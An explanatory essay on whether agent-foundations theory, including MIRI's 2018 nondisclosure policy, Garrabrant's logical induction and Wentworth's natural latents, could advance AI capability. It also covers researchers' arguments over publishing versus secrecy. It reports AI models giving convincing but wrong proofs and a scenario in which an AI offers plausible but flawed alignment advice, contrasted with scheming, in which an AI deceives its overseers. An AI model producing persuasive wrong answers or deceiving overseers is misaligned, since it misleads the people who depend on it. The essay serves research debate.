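# What agent-foundations researchers say about whether their theory could make AI more capable

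## Agent foundations and the risk in publishing it

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, aimed at making AI safe. An agent is anything that forms beliefs about its surroundings and picks actions to achieve its goals, such as a person, a chess program, or a future AI system that runs a company. The work consists mostly of definitions and theorems, with few experiments. Much of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose 2014 research agenda had "agent foundations" in its title.

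Textbook theory usually puts the agent outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game, who sees a screen, presses buttons and can't be hurt by anything in the game. A real AI system is part of its world and smaller than it. It may have to reason about altered versions of itself, and its parts can work against each other. In 2017, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), Scott Garrabrant sorted the resulting problems into four groups: decision theory (what choosing means for an agent that is part of the world), embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world bigger than itself), robust delegation (how to hand a task to a smarter successor) and subsystem alignment (how to stop an agent's parts from working against the whole).

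Garrabrant, who led this research at MIRI, is best known for logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Abram Demski wrote "Embedded Agency", the field's standard introduction, with Garrabrant, and studies when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions centres on the natural latent, a summary that an observer can recover from separate parts of a system and that explains what those parts share. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that reason with sets of probability distributions because the world is too complex to model exactly.

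All four work on safety, but a better account of good reasoning might also help someone build a better reasoner. The theory would then be dual-use, meaning it could help make AI both safer and more powerful. Capability spillover occurs when anyone uses safety research to make AI systems more powerful.

### Four routes from theory to stronger AI

Spillover could happen in several quite different ways, and a theory that is harmless on one route may not be on another.

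- Someone implements the theory as an algorithm. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new foundation for optimization to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted transparency, but a method that applied as broadly as gradient descent would presumably work for anyone who had the code.
- Engineers copy the ideas loosely. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, offered probability theory as an analogy. Probability theory alone won't sort cat pictures, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning.
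- The theory explains trained networks well enough to improve them. Suppose a theorem specifies which summary of a scene any good predictor must contain. An engineer could look for that summary inside a network, find a garbled version of it, and change the training to repair it.
- Future AI systems read it. Suppose a company asks a model to speed up its training code. The model has seen every public paper in the field, and it tries a lemma that no engineer at the company has heard of.

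### Differential progress

Differential progress is the aim of advancing safety faster than capability, so a result that also adds somewhat to capability can still be worth publishing.

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 1,000 days and the safety methods needed to handle it will arrive in 1,010, ten days late. If a researcher publishes a result that brings safety forward three days and dangerous AI forward one, the dates become 1,007 and 999, and safety is eight days late. Five such results would close the gap. A result that brings both forward one day leaves safety ten days late, and it leaves one day less for work it doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty. In general, a result that brings safety forward *s* days and dangerous AI forward *c* days narrows the gap by *s* − *c* days.

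Whether it is harmful to advance AI capability more than alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) depends on how hard alignment is. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a conversation about the year Kwa spent at MIRI. In it, he describes a graph of alignment progress against AI capability, on which a research programme with heavy spillover moves far along the capability axis but also some way up the alignment axis. If alignment is easy, the programme makes enough alignment progress before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If alignment is hard, AGI comes first and the programme has done harm. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment could therefore agree on how much a result advances capability and alignment and still disagree about publishing it.

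In practice nobody can measure the three and the one. Soares's reason was that an insight's consequences may take five or ten years to show. A researcher may not be able to tell early on whether an insight resembles probability theory or interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to guarantee the size of the error and will never make a computer faster. If today's methods are about to produce AGI anyway, *c* also shrinks towards zero, because new theory has little time to feed into capability. Soares thought this plausible but would not adopt a policy that was safe only if it were true. The safety figure looks no easier to measure, since it requires guessing when someone else would have found the same result, in a field that has not agreed on what would count as finished. Demski objects to using differential progress as a guide.

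### MIRI's 2018 disclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that results would stay private unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI said this shift began in early 2017, and Soares's post quotes Anna Salamon, a board member, recalling that the group "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

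Soares gave other reasons besides spillover, and much of the post is about how researchers think. MIRI's staff knew that an alignment idea might turn out to help capability, and many of them shied away from ideas they hadn't yet vetted. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let researchers discuss ideas with colleagues first and vet them only before MIRI published. Soares also thought that writing for outsiders took time MIRI didn't have, and that half-formed notes would do outsiders little good. He compared such notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations. Keeping a result private also left MIRI free to decide later whom to tell.

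The evidence about flinching, including Soares's, is self-report, which is probably the only kind available. The claim that early results were of little use to others was based on machine-learning researchers not using logical induction. That claim is weaker now because an AI system that reads everything might use results those researchers didn't, which makes the case for delaying publication somewhat stronger than it looked in 2018.

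Soares conceded that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, but he still expected it to speed up research on balance.

MIRI's announcements contain no exemption for agent foundations, but MIRI treated that work more openly than the rest. Four days after announcing its nondisclosure policy, MIRI published a fundraising post (2018) that applied the policy to the new, software-heavy research directions and listed recent public results in agent foundations, including Garrabrant's taxonomy of the ways a measure fails once someone optimizes for it. In *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI called "Embedded Agency", released in 2018, the biggest publication in that line of work. But in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI wrote that most of its *other* research programmes were also nondisclosed by default, and that its public work was not representative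 of the whole. The two public pieces it found most interesting that year were in agent foundations: Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a framework in which the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up a situation.

So the rule probably covered agent foundations, though work was released often. Outsiders can't tell how much stayed private, so what Garrabrant and Demski published in those years may be a filtered sample of what they found.

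Soares wrote in the 2020 update that the research the policy was mainly meant to protect had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI turned towards persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI (2024) confirmed that policy, communications and technical governance now came ahead of technical alignment research. The agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. The newsletter *MIRI updates* (2024) explains that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. It does not cite spillover as a reason. The departure did not formally end the policy, but it removed much of the research the policy could apply to.

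### What secrecy cost

Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team worked inside what Kwa called an info bubble. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they needed Soares's approval to share Soares's ideas outside the bubble. Because the point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, any idea a member had might derive from one of Soares's, and they needed a long conversation about its origins before sharing it. Kwa said this mostly discouraged them from sharing anything.

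Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because they were too close to capability insights. Kwa thought the project would more likely have succeeded with full access to them. The secrecy delayed criticism too. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had earlier recruited for MIRI, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if they had talked sooner. Kwa suggested working in public until the results start to look impressive and only then going private, reasoning that a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once.

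Jeremy Gillen, who joined the same team in May 2023, disagreed with much of this. Gillen found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and learned more in those months than in any other period of life. But Gillen also thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and that communication problems with Soares had slowed it by a factor of about two. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual methods. The effect of secrecy can't be separated from these other problems.

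Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, covered a longer period at MIRI and described feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. There had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to Demski, what that would be. Secret research also lacks the feedback that public research gets, and Demski's impression was that this slows it down significantly. Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018. Neither had measurements, but I'd give Demski's impression more weight because Demski wrote after years under the policy and Soares wrote near its start. Demski planned to make future research more open, but still thought some work should be secret, roughly the dangerous capabilities work.

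Some outsiders foresaw problems with the policy. In the comments under Rob Bensinger's link post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a doctoral student writing as TurnTrout said it would be frustrating if dissertation work duplicated what MIRI already knew. Another commenter, Ben Pace, thought the policy was sensible for making research progress but very bad for building a field.

### The 2023 argument against withholding safety research

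The broadest attack on this kind of caution is an October 2023 essay sarcastically titled *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. ("Timelines" are estimates of how soon AGI will arrive.) The essay criticizes what it calls individual withdrawal, where people who worry about AI risk avoid AI work, or keep their safety research private, so as not to speed AI up. Its argument doesn't cover government bans, which also bind people who aren't worried, or voluntary agreements between companies, which could affect only worried companies.

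The essayist makes three main arguments against withholding safety research. First, the people building powerful systems never see the research, so the gap between them and the safety community widens. Second, the research gets worse because researchers avoid risky topics and stop talking freely, even to each other. Third, anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence will have to know how to build a general intelligence, so a researcher who avoids everything with implications for capability will avoid whatever might have worked. The essayist says that, in return, the world reaches the same outcome slightly later, but doesn't estimate how much later.

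The point about promising work seems to me to apply to agent foundations more than the point about the gap, which is weaker there because, by Soares's account, the people building AI systems had shown little interest in the theory when they could read it. One commenter, however, thought MIRI's decline supported the essay, and attributed MIRI's loss of influence partly to publishing so little.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most substantial reply. Byrnes accepted many of the drawbacks the essay raised but rejected its general conclusion, arguing that researchers should weigh each result separately. Byrnes also described a case the essay misses, in which an idea is important if true and anyone who builds AGI will have to discover it along the way. A safety researcher can then keep the idea private, continue thinking about it, and discuss it openly once somebody else has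 published it. Byrnes called not publishing a clear win in such cases, but that holds only if other safety researchers don't need the idea in the meantime.

The essayist answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to reduce risk. Byrnes found this confused. He said that if faster AI does no harm, the essayist should argue that directly. But if it does some harm, ignoring that harm in every decision is a bad plan, because sometimes the speed-up is large and the safety benefit tiny.

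Other commenters questioned how much spillover there had ever been. One thought that safety researchers' net contribution to deep-learning capability "effectively rounds to zero", with some interpretability work (the study of what happens inside trained networks) as the nearest exception. If so, withholding research has achieved very little, but the commenter gave no figures to support this impression. Another defended caution, arguing that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models, so researchers lose little by setting aside the empirical work that advances capability.

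Byrnes reported publishing some ideas and holding back others on this case-by-case basis. Byrnes found the process "super annoying and stressful" and never knew whether the decisions were right, but still preferred it to any blanket policy.

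## Logical induction: Garrabrant's result and Demski's case for applying it

Ordinary probability theory can't describe an educated guess about mathematics, because its laws require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, as it implies every mathematical truth, so anyone who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't computed the digit would put the probability of a 7 at 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard by which that 10% counts as good reasoning, and an algorithm that meets it.

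### Prices and traders

The method treats beliefs as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share, worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 10% probability and will buy or sell at that price. Each day the reasoner posts new prices. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner tries to price each sentence accurately before the prover reaches it.

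A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. An efficient trader's computing time on day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has established so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all the days, those values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

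Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover proves the sentence on day 20. The trader could have lost at most ten dollars before then, and it gains 50 cents a day forever afterward, so this market fails the test. The floor on losses rules out reckless gambling. A trader that buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 may profit every time, but its possible losses have no limit.

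Some digits of pi are so far out that nobody can compute them by the day their price is due. If the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader can sell one share for each new digit. About one digit in ten turns out to be a 7, so on a thousand shares the trader collects 150 dollars and eventually pays out about 100. It limits its risk by capping the number of unsettled shares. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could make the same profit by buying instead. The opportunity disappears only near 10 cents, so the prices of new digits must approach 10 cents. If some efficient method could pick out digits that were likelier to be 7s, a trader would use it and the prices would move accordingly. Once the prover settles a particular digit, the price of that sentence goes to a dollar or to zero.

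In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have just two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. One of the ten is self-trust, which means that a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least about 95%, given that it will later rate the sentence above 95%. Self-trust bears directly on Demski's question of when an agent can trust a modified version of itself.

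### Why nobody runs it, and what an engineer could borrow

The proof that such markets exist also shows how to build one. The procedure lists all the efficient traders and, on day *n*, uses the first *n*. It limits what each can lose, then adds up their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These daily limits (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on) never add up to more than one, so the combined trader never makes more than a dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too, so none can.

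Suitable prices exist only because traders must respond smoothly to small price changes. For example, the market might have to price the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, in which case everyone should buy, and false otherwise, in which case everyone should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. When they shift gradually, there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell.

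The algorithm finds its prices by trying one possible list after another, which is extremely slow. No computable formula can predict how long a provable sentence's price takes to get close to a dollar, because a program could use that formula to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. Users also can't direct the algorithm's computation toward one conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and called their runtime "abysmal".

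Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their way of combining advice would eventually yield useful algorithms. They compared it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Although no computer can run the ideal predictor that theory describes, its basic idea (consult many experts, reward accuracy, penalize complexity) is now common in machine learning.

The new part is that the experts only have to detect when the current beliefs don't fit together, without predicting anything themselves. Suppose a language model, asked in separate conversations, gives 80% to "this function works on every input" and 40% to "this function crashes on an empty list". The claims can't both be true, so a small checking program with no other information about the function could sell the model a share in each for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. An engineer could then train the model until bets like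 that stopped making money. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed nothing so specific, and it might not work well, but this sort of loose copying could turn an unusable algorithm into a capability gain.

### What Garrabrant has said and published

Garrabrant seems to have made no direct public statement about whether logical induction could make AI more capable, though there may be one in a forum comment or an interview. "Logical Induction" (2016) mentions helping AI scientists get guarantees of reliability in its discussion of applications, but does not mention misuse there.

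The closing part of "Embedded Agency", MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), comes closest to the subject. It says the motive is for the people who build general AI to be able to understand their systems and be confident in how they will behave. It also predicts that researchers who aim only to make systems more capable probably won't work out most of these concepts along the way. Evolution, after all, built human brains by brute force, without any such understanding. The theory could still help make AI more capable, even if capability can apparently advance without it. In Soares's example, developers could do without probability theory, but it still helped them. The passage doesn't discuss such cases or what to publish.

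Logical induction came out in full, with proofs, after the check for danger that Anna Salamon recalled. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reissued *Embedded Agency* as a paper and revised it in 2020. *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant 2021) presented a new mathematical framework for reasoning about cause and time. In posts on MIRI's blog, Garrabrant announced a public video talk about the framework. He opened the talk by saying that his main motivation is to reduce existential risk, which he tries to do by working out how to align advanced AI. A month later he discussed the framework on episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021). So he kept publishing major work while MIRI's research was nondisclosed by default. He may have thought the risk was small, or thought it was worth taking, and his publishing record is consistent with both.

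### Demski's argument about slop

Demski has been much more explicit. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025), he described a colleague's worry that publishing almost any safety research could do net harm, because future AIs will read it and may not be aligned.

Demski argued the opposite. Language models already help to build the next generation of language models, and he expected them to do more of this while people were still partly in charge. At some point, the people or the AIs might make a mistake that can't be undone. He compared the situation to crossing unknown country in a large group that nobody can leave. Even if you don't trust how the group makes decisions, you will share its fate, so you want it to know some things, though perhaps not things it would be likely to use to harm itself. For each piece of information, he asked whether publishing it would make an irreversible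 mistake more or less likely.

Demski took his view of which failure to fear from Wentworth, who had argued that slop is more likely to cause disaster than scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers. In Wentworth's story, as Demski quotes it, a company builds an AI good enough to speed up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces slop, an answer that looks fine but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence, and the company's alignment team has only worked on weaker systems. The company believes it has a solution and builds the superintelligence.

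Demski found this plausible partly because of his experience using models in his own work. When he described a technical problem and asked for a proof, he would get a convincing answer, then find on close reading that one of its steps assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for some time, and he took even longer to find the holes in those from OpenAI's o1. He called such output "worse than useless" and thought the models produced convincing answers rather than correct ones whenever the two conflicted.

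Demski wanted models that use what they know in every context where it applies, that follow reasons to an answer instead of justifying one already chosen, and that can tell when they don't know something. Logical induction seemed to him a plausible formal sketch of that kind of reasoning, with guarantees that today's reasoning models lack. He answered "I think it is plausible" both to whether its ideas could improve modern AI and to whether anyone should try. In a footnote to the second answer, he added that a number of people he knows had long considered this a risk, because they thought the result would be net-negative if mainstream AI took capability insights from logical induction.

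In the comments under the post, Demski illustrated his case with two imagined worlds. In both, someone invents "belief propagation" for language models, which lets a model use whatever it knows in one conversation in almost any other.

- In the first world the inventor keeps it secret to avoid advancing capability. Two years later GPT-7 proposes safety measures that are superhumanly convincing and inadequate, and they become the standard. By then it is too late to publish, because nobody would notice. After a few more rounds of development, everyone is dead.
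- In the second the inventor publishes, and the method replaces the current way of training reasoning models. GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically. AI progress is faster but, in Demski's telling, significantly safer.

He admitted that the story assumes an unrealistically good idea. It also assumes that the idea makes GPT-7 honest about safety, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. Still, it shows that keeping a result secret can also harm people.

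Demski wrote that this kind of work was "very probably dual-use" and that he expected it to accelerate capabilities. He objected that the idea of differential progress puts safety and capability on one scale, and so misses the effect of AI that helps everyone make fewer mistakes. He compared the choice to giving magic shoes to a teenager who keeps running near cliffs. The shoes make the teenager faster, but also quicker to react and a bit wiser. Demski would hand them over if they raised the chance of reaching adulthood, even if they reduced the expected time spent as a teenager, but he called it a tough call.

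He also said he would change his mind if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed. In that case, he agreed that sharing almost any capability-relevant insight with them is a bad idea. He wrote that the post's title has a question mark because "this all feels conjectural to me".

One commenter would have kept belief propagation among a few trusted people and taken it to the companies only in the last months before AI began rapidly improving itself. Demski thought that plan was doomed, because training runs would cost more by then and an outsider would find it harder to do anything significant. He said that if the plan depends on the companies listening eventually, it is better to start early.

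### Is less slop just more capability?

The main objection in the comments was that AI which produces slop is simply weak AI, so fixing the slop means making AI more powerful. One commenter asked why a model whose safety ideas sound good but don't work would have better ideas for improving itself. Demski answered that companies can quickly test whether a self-improvement works in the short term and throw away the failures. He said long-term effects are much harder to check, so the dangerous ideas are the ones that appear to work.

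Another commenter, reconstructing Demski's argument, had imagined work that brings safety-relevant abilities forward three days and dangerous ones forward one day. Byrnes, who had defended case-by-case secrecy in 2023, thought the work would bring both forward equally. In his view, the main thing AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous superintelligence is the ability to form coherent and correct understandings of complicated subjects, and removing slop means giving it that ability. He added that if safety researchers only want better AI assistants, they could do nothing for six months and get them anyway.

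Demski replied, in a comment collected in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*, that capability isn't a single number. He pictured a landscape of tasks, with easy ones in the middle and hard ones further out. A model that extrapolates badly does very well up to some point and then fails suddenly, as if at a cliff. People test it on the easier tasks, see excellent results, and trust it on tasks past the cliff. The model may not detect the change either. A model that extrapolates well gets worse gradually, which gives its users some warning. Demski accepted that better extrapolation would probably make capabilities spread a lot faster, but he thought self-improvement was particularly dangerous with cliffs.

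This is a good reason to prefer one kind of AI to another equally powerful kind, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's follow-up question about timing. Byrnes expects AI to become good at extrapolating at some point on the way to superintelligence, whoever works on it. Suppose that happens three years early, and superintelligence still follows two years later. Safety researchers get the same two years with the better assistants, but they lose three years of other work. Demski's plan therefore helps only if AI can cause a catastrophe while it still extrapolates badly. He seems to believe this, since he expects AI tools to impress people for longer and longer without fixing the underlying problem. Byrnes doubted that anything bad at extrapolating would deserve to be called superintelligence, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a company could make a fatal mistake with help from AI well short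 of that.

### What has happened to the premise since

Demski continued in the same direction later in February 2025 with "Dream, Truth, & Good". He confirmed in a comment that the post was effectively a more detailed follow-up, and that dual-use work was "very much what I had in mind". Discussing the proposal, he publicly suggested training a language model with a separate label for each author in its data, so that it could learn who tends to write what. In January 2026 he linked back to the slop essay from "Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)", which suggests the question still interested him. That post predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so we can't infer from it whether they changed his mind.

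In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Demski said that if a proof became too subtle for him to judge, he would ask the model for a version that a computer could check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. By late 2026 AI had solved major open problems in mathematics, and many of the proofs came in that form. By his own test, part of his case, the complaint that AI proofs are worse than useless, is out of date, at least for the best models. Nothing public suggests that anyone needed logical induction to fix the problem, which supports Byrnes's expectation that capability researchers would fix it by themselves.

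The slop that Wentworth described is advice about safety, though, and a proof checker can't test whether a safety plan is good. A model that can't distinguish good safety proposals from bad ones is unlikely to catch its own bad ones, however good it is at mathematics. So better proofs don't refute this part of Demski's premise.

It isn't clear that logical induction would help with this, although it can constrain beliefs about questions that nobody ever settles. Suppose the prover establishes that at least one of two sentences is true but can never say which, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays five dollars for holdings worth at least ten. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls this theory the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, singles out its ability to give unprovable sentences sensible probabilities.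 But such bets only make beliefs consistent with one another, and a model could hold perfectly consistent views about a safety plan and be wrong about all of them. In the pi example, the price moved to 10 cents because the prover eventually settled each digit. Nothing can similarly settle whether a plan to align a superintelligence works until somebody builds one.

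## Natural abstractions: Wentworth's theory and its possible uses

A person and a neural network that both study photographs of forests might each end up with a concept of "tree". According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds that learn from the same world should settle on many of the same concepts, because the world makes those concepts useful. If that is right, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI.

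In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) illustrates the idea with an ideal gas, a simplified gas whose molecules bounce around in a box. Nobody knows every molecule's exact position and speed, and each collision multiplies the error in any estimate of them. If each collision made the error ten times bigger, an error of one part in a trillion would ruin the prediction after twelve collisions. Soon nothing about the starting arrangement helps an observer predict the molecules except the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which the collisions don't change. These are enough to work out how common each speed is, and even a superintelligence could do no better, because the limit comes from the chaos in the gas.

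Wentworth is betting that "tree" and "window" are like energy in this respect. That is a big step, because energy has a conservation law and trees and windows do not.

### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity, often one that nobody observes directly, that explains what somebody does observe. Divide a system into two parts. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so once you know it, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
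- Redundancy: you can recover the latent from either part alone.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and you split the record into two halves. If 350 of the first 500 flips are heads, you will expect about 350 heads in the second half too. But if you had known from the start that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, you would have learned nothing about the second half from the first. So the bias mediates between the halves. The bias is also roughly redundant, because you can estimate it to within about 0.02 from either half alone. With 100,000 flips, you could estimate it to within about 0.002 from either half.

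Other summaries of the flips fail one of the conditions. You can tell from either half that the coin favours heads, but if that is all you know, you can still use the first half to predict whether the second will have about 300 heads or 350. A full list of the first 500 flips trivially mediates between the halves, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second half.

Together, the conditions limit how differently two minds can summarize the same thing. Suppose you can recover your summary *R* from either half, and a stranger's summary *M* makes the halves independent. Given *M*, each half still determines *R*, and two independent halves can always agree on *R* only if *M* has already fixed its value. The stranger's summary therefore contains yours, perhaps under another name or mixed with other information.

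The argument survives small errors. Write *X*₁ and *X*₂ for the halves, *H* for remaining uncertainty in bits, and *I* for the bits that one half still reveals about the other:

*H*(*R* | *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *M*) + *H*(*R* | *X*₁) + *H*(*R* | *X*₂)

If the conditions nearly hold, the right-hand side is small, so someone who knows *M* is nearly certain of *R*.

Soares complained in a review of Wentworth's work that an earlier theorem offered nothing like this. The theorem described an infinite list of variables and a summary that captured whatever information reached arbitrarily far along the list. Soares couldn't find a version that behaved well for finite lists, and neither could Wentworth when Soares pressed him. Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows, so the theorem did not apply to them. He had arrived at the same hope independently at MIRI and thought the theorem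 could plausibly be repaired, but he found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

Natural latents deal with the objection about finite systems, because the inequality holds for 1,000 flips, or for an office tower with 400 windows whose usual tint you can work out from either half of the building. Soares also worried that it might be circular to define a window by what other windows have in common. That worry remains, because someone still has to decide what the parts are before comparing them, although Wentworth thinks the conditions can sometimes help with grouping too. The 2025 update lists other gaps. The theory might pick out a gas's pressure and temperature as the quantities to track, but it doesn't supply the law that connects them, and it explains little about how a mind would represent either. Wentworth writes that one could reasonably call natural latents the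 only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and he is now looking for the next one.

### The plan, and where it could strengthen AI

Wentworth (2021), in *The Plan*, proposed to clear up basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) changed the ending, and the 2025 update keeps the new one:

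1. Understand abstraction well enough to read a network's internal concepts reliably.
2. Look through an AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal.
3. Redirect the AI's search towards that goal.

The last step assumes that the AI contains a general search process that will work towards whatever goal it is given. For example, a logistics AI might search for the cheapest delivery schedule and also have a concept of what its operator wants. An engineer who could locate both the search's goal and that concept might replace the goal with the concept and leave the search process unchanged.

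Every step could also make AI more capable. The understanding from step 1 might improve training. In his 2025 dialogue *Why not just train for interpretability*, Wentworth argues that researchers can't make networks readable by guessing what their natural units are, any more than they could draw a map of New York that way. One commenter replied that such guesses hurt performance only when they conflict with the true structure. If researchers discovered part of that structure and built it in, training would have less to search through, and the system would become easier to read and more capable. The commenter worried about a midpoint at which researchers know enough to boost capability but not enough to ensure safety.

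Another commenter, who had worked on training readable networks, doubted that even a full understanding of a GPT model would make training much cheaper. The commenter thought ordinary capability research would yield vastly more for the same effort.

Step 2 would produce a measuring instrument, which Wentworth called a "thermometer of abstraction" in 2021. Engineers could use it to find and repair garbled concepts. There is already commercial interest in such work. Goodfire's *Intentional design* compares training to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket, and the company wants to guide training using its understanding of networks' internals.

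Step 3 would be valuable to anyone selling AI, and Wentworth is counting on that. When a commenter asked what he would do if his work on redirecting networks went unexpectedly well, he said that he and his collaborator David Lorell would release a product. He said it would control an image generator or language model through its internals, work far better than prompting, and leave the big companies rushing to catch up. He expected the methods to be widely adopted within weeks if he and Lorell published them.

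Wentworth's general argument for theory is that engineering works well in exactly those fields where the theoretical foundations are already solid. He argues that trial and error mostly fails unless theory has narrowed down what to try. He offers this as a reason to do safety research, but the argument isn't specific to safety. If he is right, a solid theory of abstraction should also save capability researchers a lot of failed experiments, though Wentworth doesn't draw this inference in the update.

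The history of deep learning counts against the inference, since networks improved enormously without such a theory. Wentworth's explanation is that researchers used to write concepts into AI by hand and mostly chose bad ones. He says brute-force training then let systems learn natural concepts on their own, but in a form people can't see. Capability researchers can often make progress without seeing these concepts, but someone who wants to choose an AI's goal from among them has to see them, so on this account the theory should help safety more than capability.

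A commenter on the 2025 update argued that concepts like "love" and "humor" depend on how human minds are built and may not be natural for an AI. If natural abstractions cover circuits and molecules but not human values, the theory could help people build an AI that is better at engineering without providing a safe goal for it.

### What Wentworth says about publishing

Wentworth accepts that understanding agency and intelligence naturally yields insights relevant to capability. He would still publish most theory, because by default "nobody cares". He argues that few people read a typical theoretical result and almost none try to use it. Turning one into something that works takes at least months and often requires further insights, so practitioners sensibly wait for an impressive demonstration.

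He therefore thinks theorists needn't worry much about privacy as long as they don't publish flashy demos, aren't well known outside alignment, and aren't working on something that would immediately advance capability by a lot. If he had an idea that would do that, he would not publish it, and might tell nobody, at least until he had tested it on a small scale. He added that he doesn't much trust his own judgment on security.

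Byrnes objected that the people to worry about are pioneers, who already know roughly what they need. He compared them to someone trying to build the first rocket, who ignores the news about faster trains and digs through obscure papers on heat-resistant tiles. Wentworth said he was "basically convinced" that obscurity was a weaker defence against such people. He reasoned that there is so little technical work on abstraction that a pioneer looking for some could very plausibly find his, and wouldn't need a demo to see its value.

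Another commenter worried that a researcher might publish 95% of the insights behind a breakthrough, each of them harmless, and that a stranger could then add the rest. Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% would cut the time outsiders needed to complete the breakthrough by maybe 10%, and publishing all of it by maybe 20%, provided there was no flashy demo. He compared the incomplete work to a nearly finished software library, which people tend to ignore and rewrite from scratch. But if outsiders would otherwise need ten years, they would finish one or two years sooner by his estimates, which is not a small difference when safety work is running late.

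Wentworth granted part of the objection. He acknowledged that his theory is most likely to help capability in the same worlds where it is useful for alignment, so those are the worlds where he would most regret publishing it. In the same discussion, he wrote that any team able to solve alignment could very easily build AGI. He also rejected the simplest version of differential progress, saying that a better ratio of alignment to capability research isn't enough for humanity to survive.

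Wentworth's actions mostly match what he says. He has published his plans, his results on natural latents and a list of the problems he is stuck on. But when he explained in public how soon he expected AGI, he declined to say which technical obstacles he thought remained, because describing them might help someone overcome them.

The product he hopes to release is harder to reconcile with his rules. It would be a flashy demo, and he has warned that anyone who relies on obscurity must stay uninteresting until they are confident their earlier work is safe. A successful product would give every AI company a reason to go back and read years of public theory. Obscurity also doesn't stop AI systems from reading the work, though another commenter thought this was good on the whole because it would make AI better at alignment research.

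### When to go private

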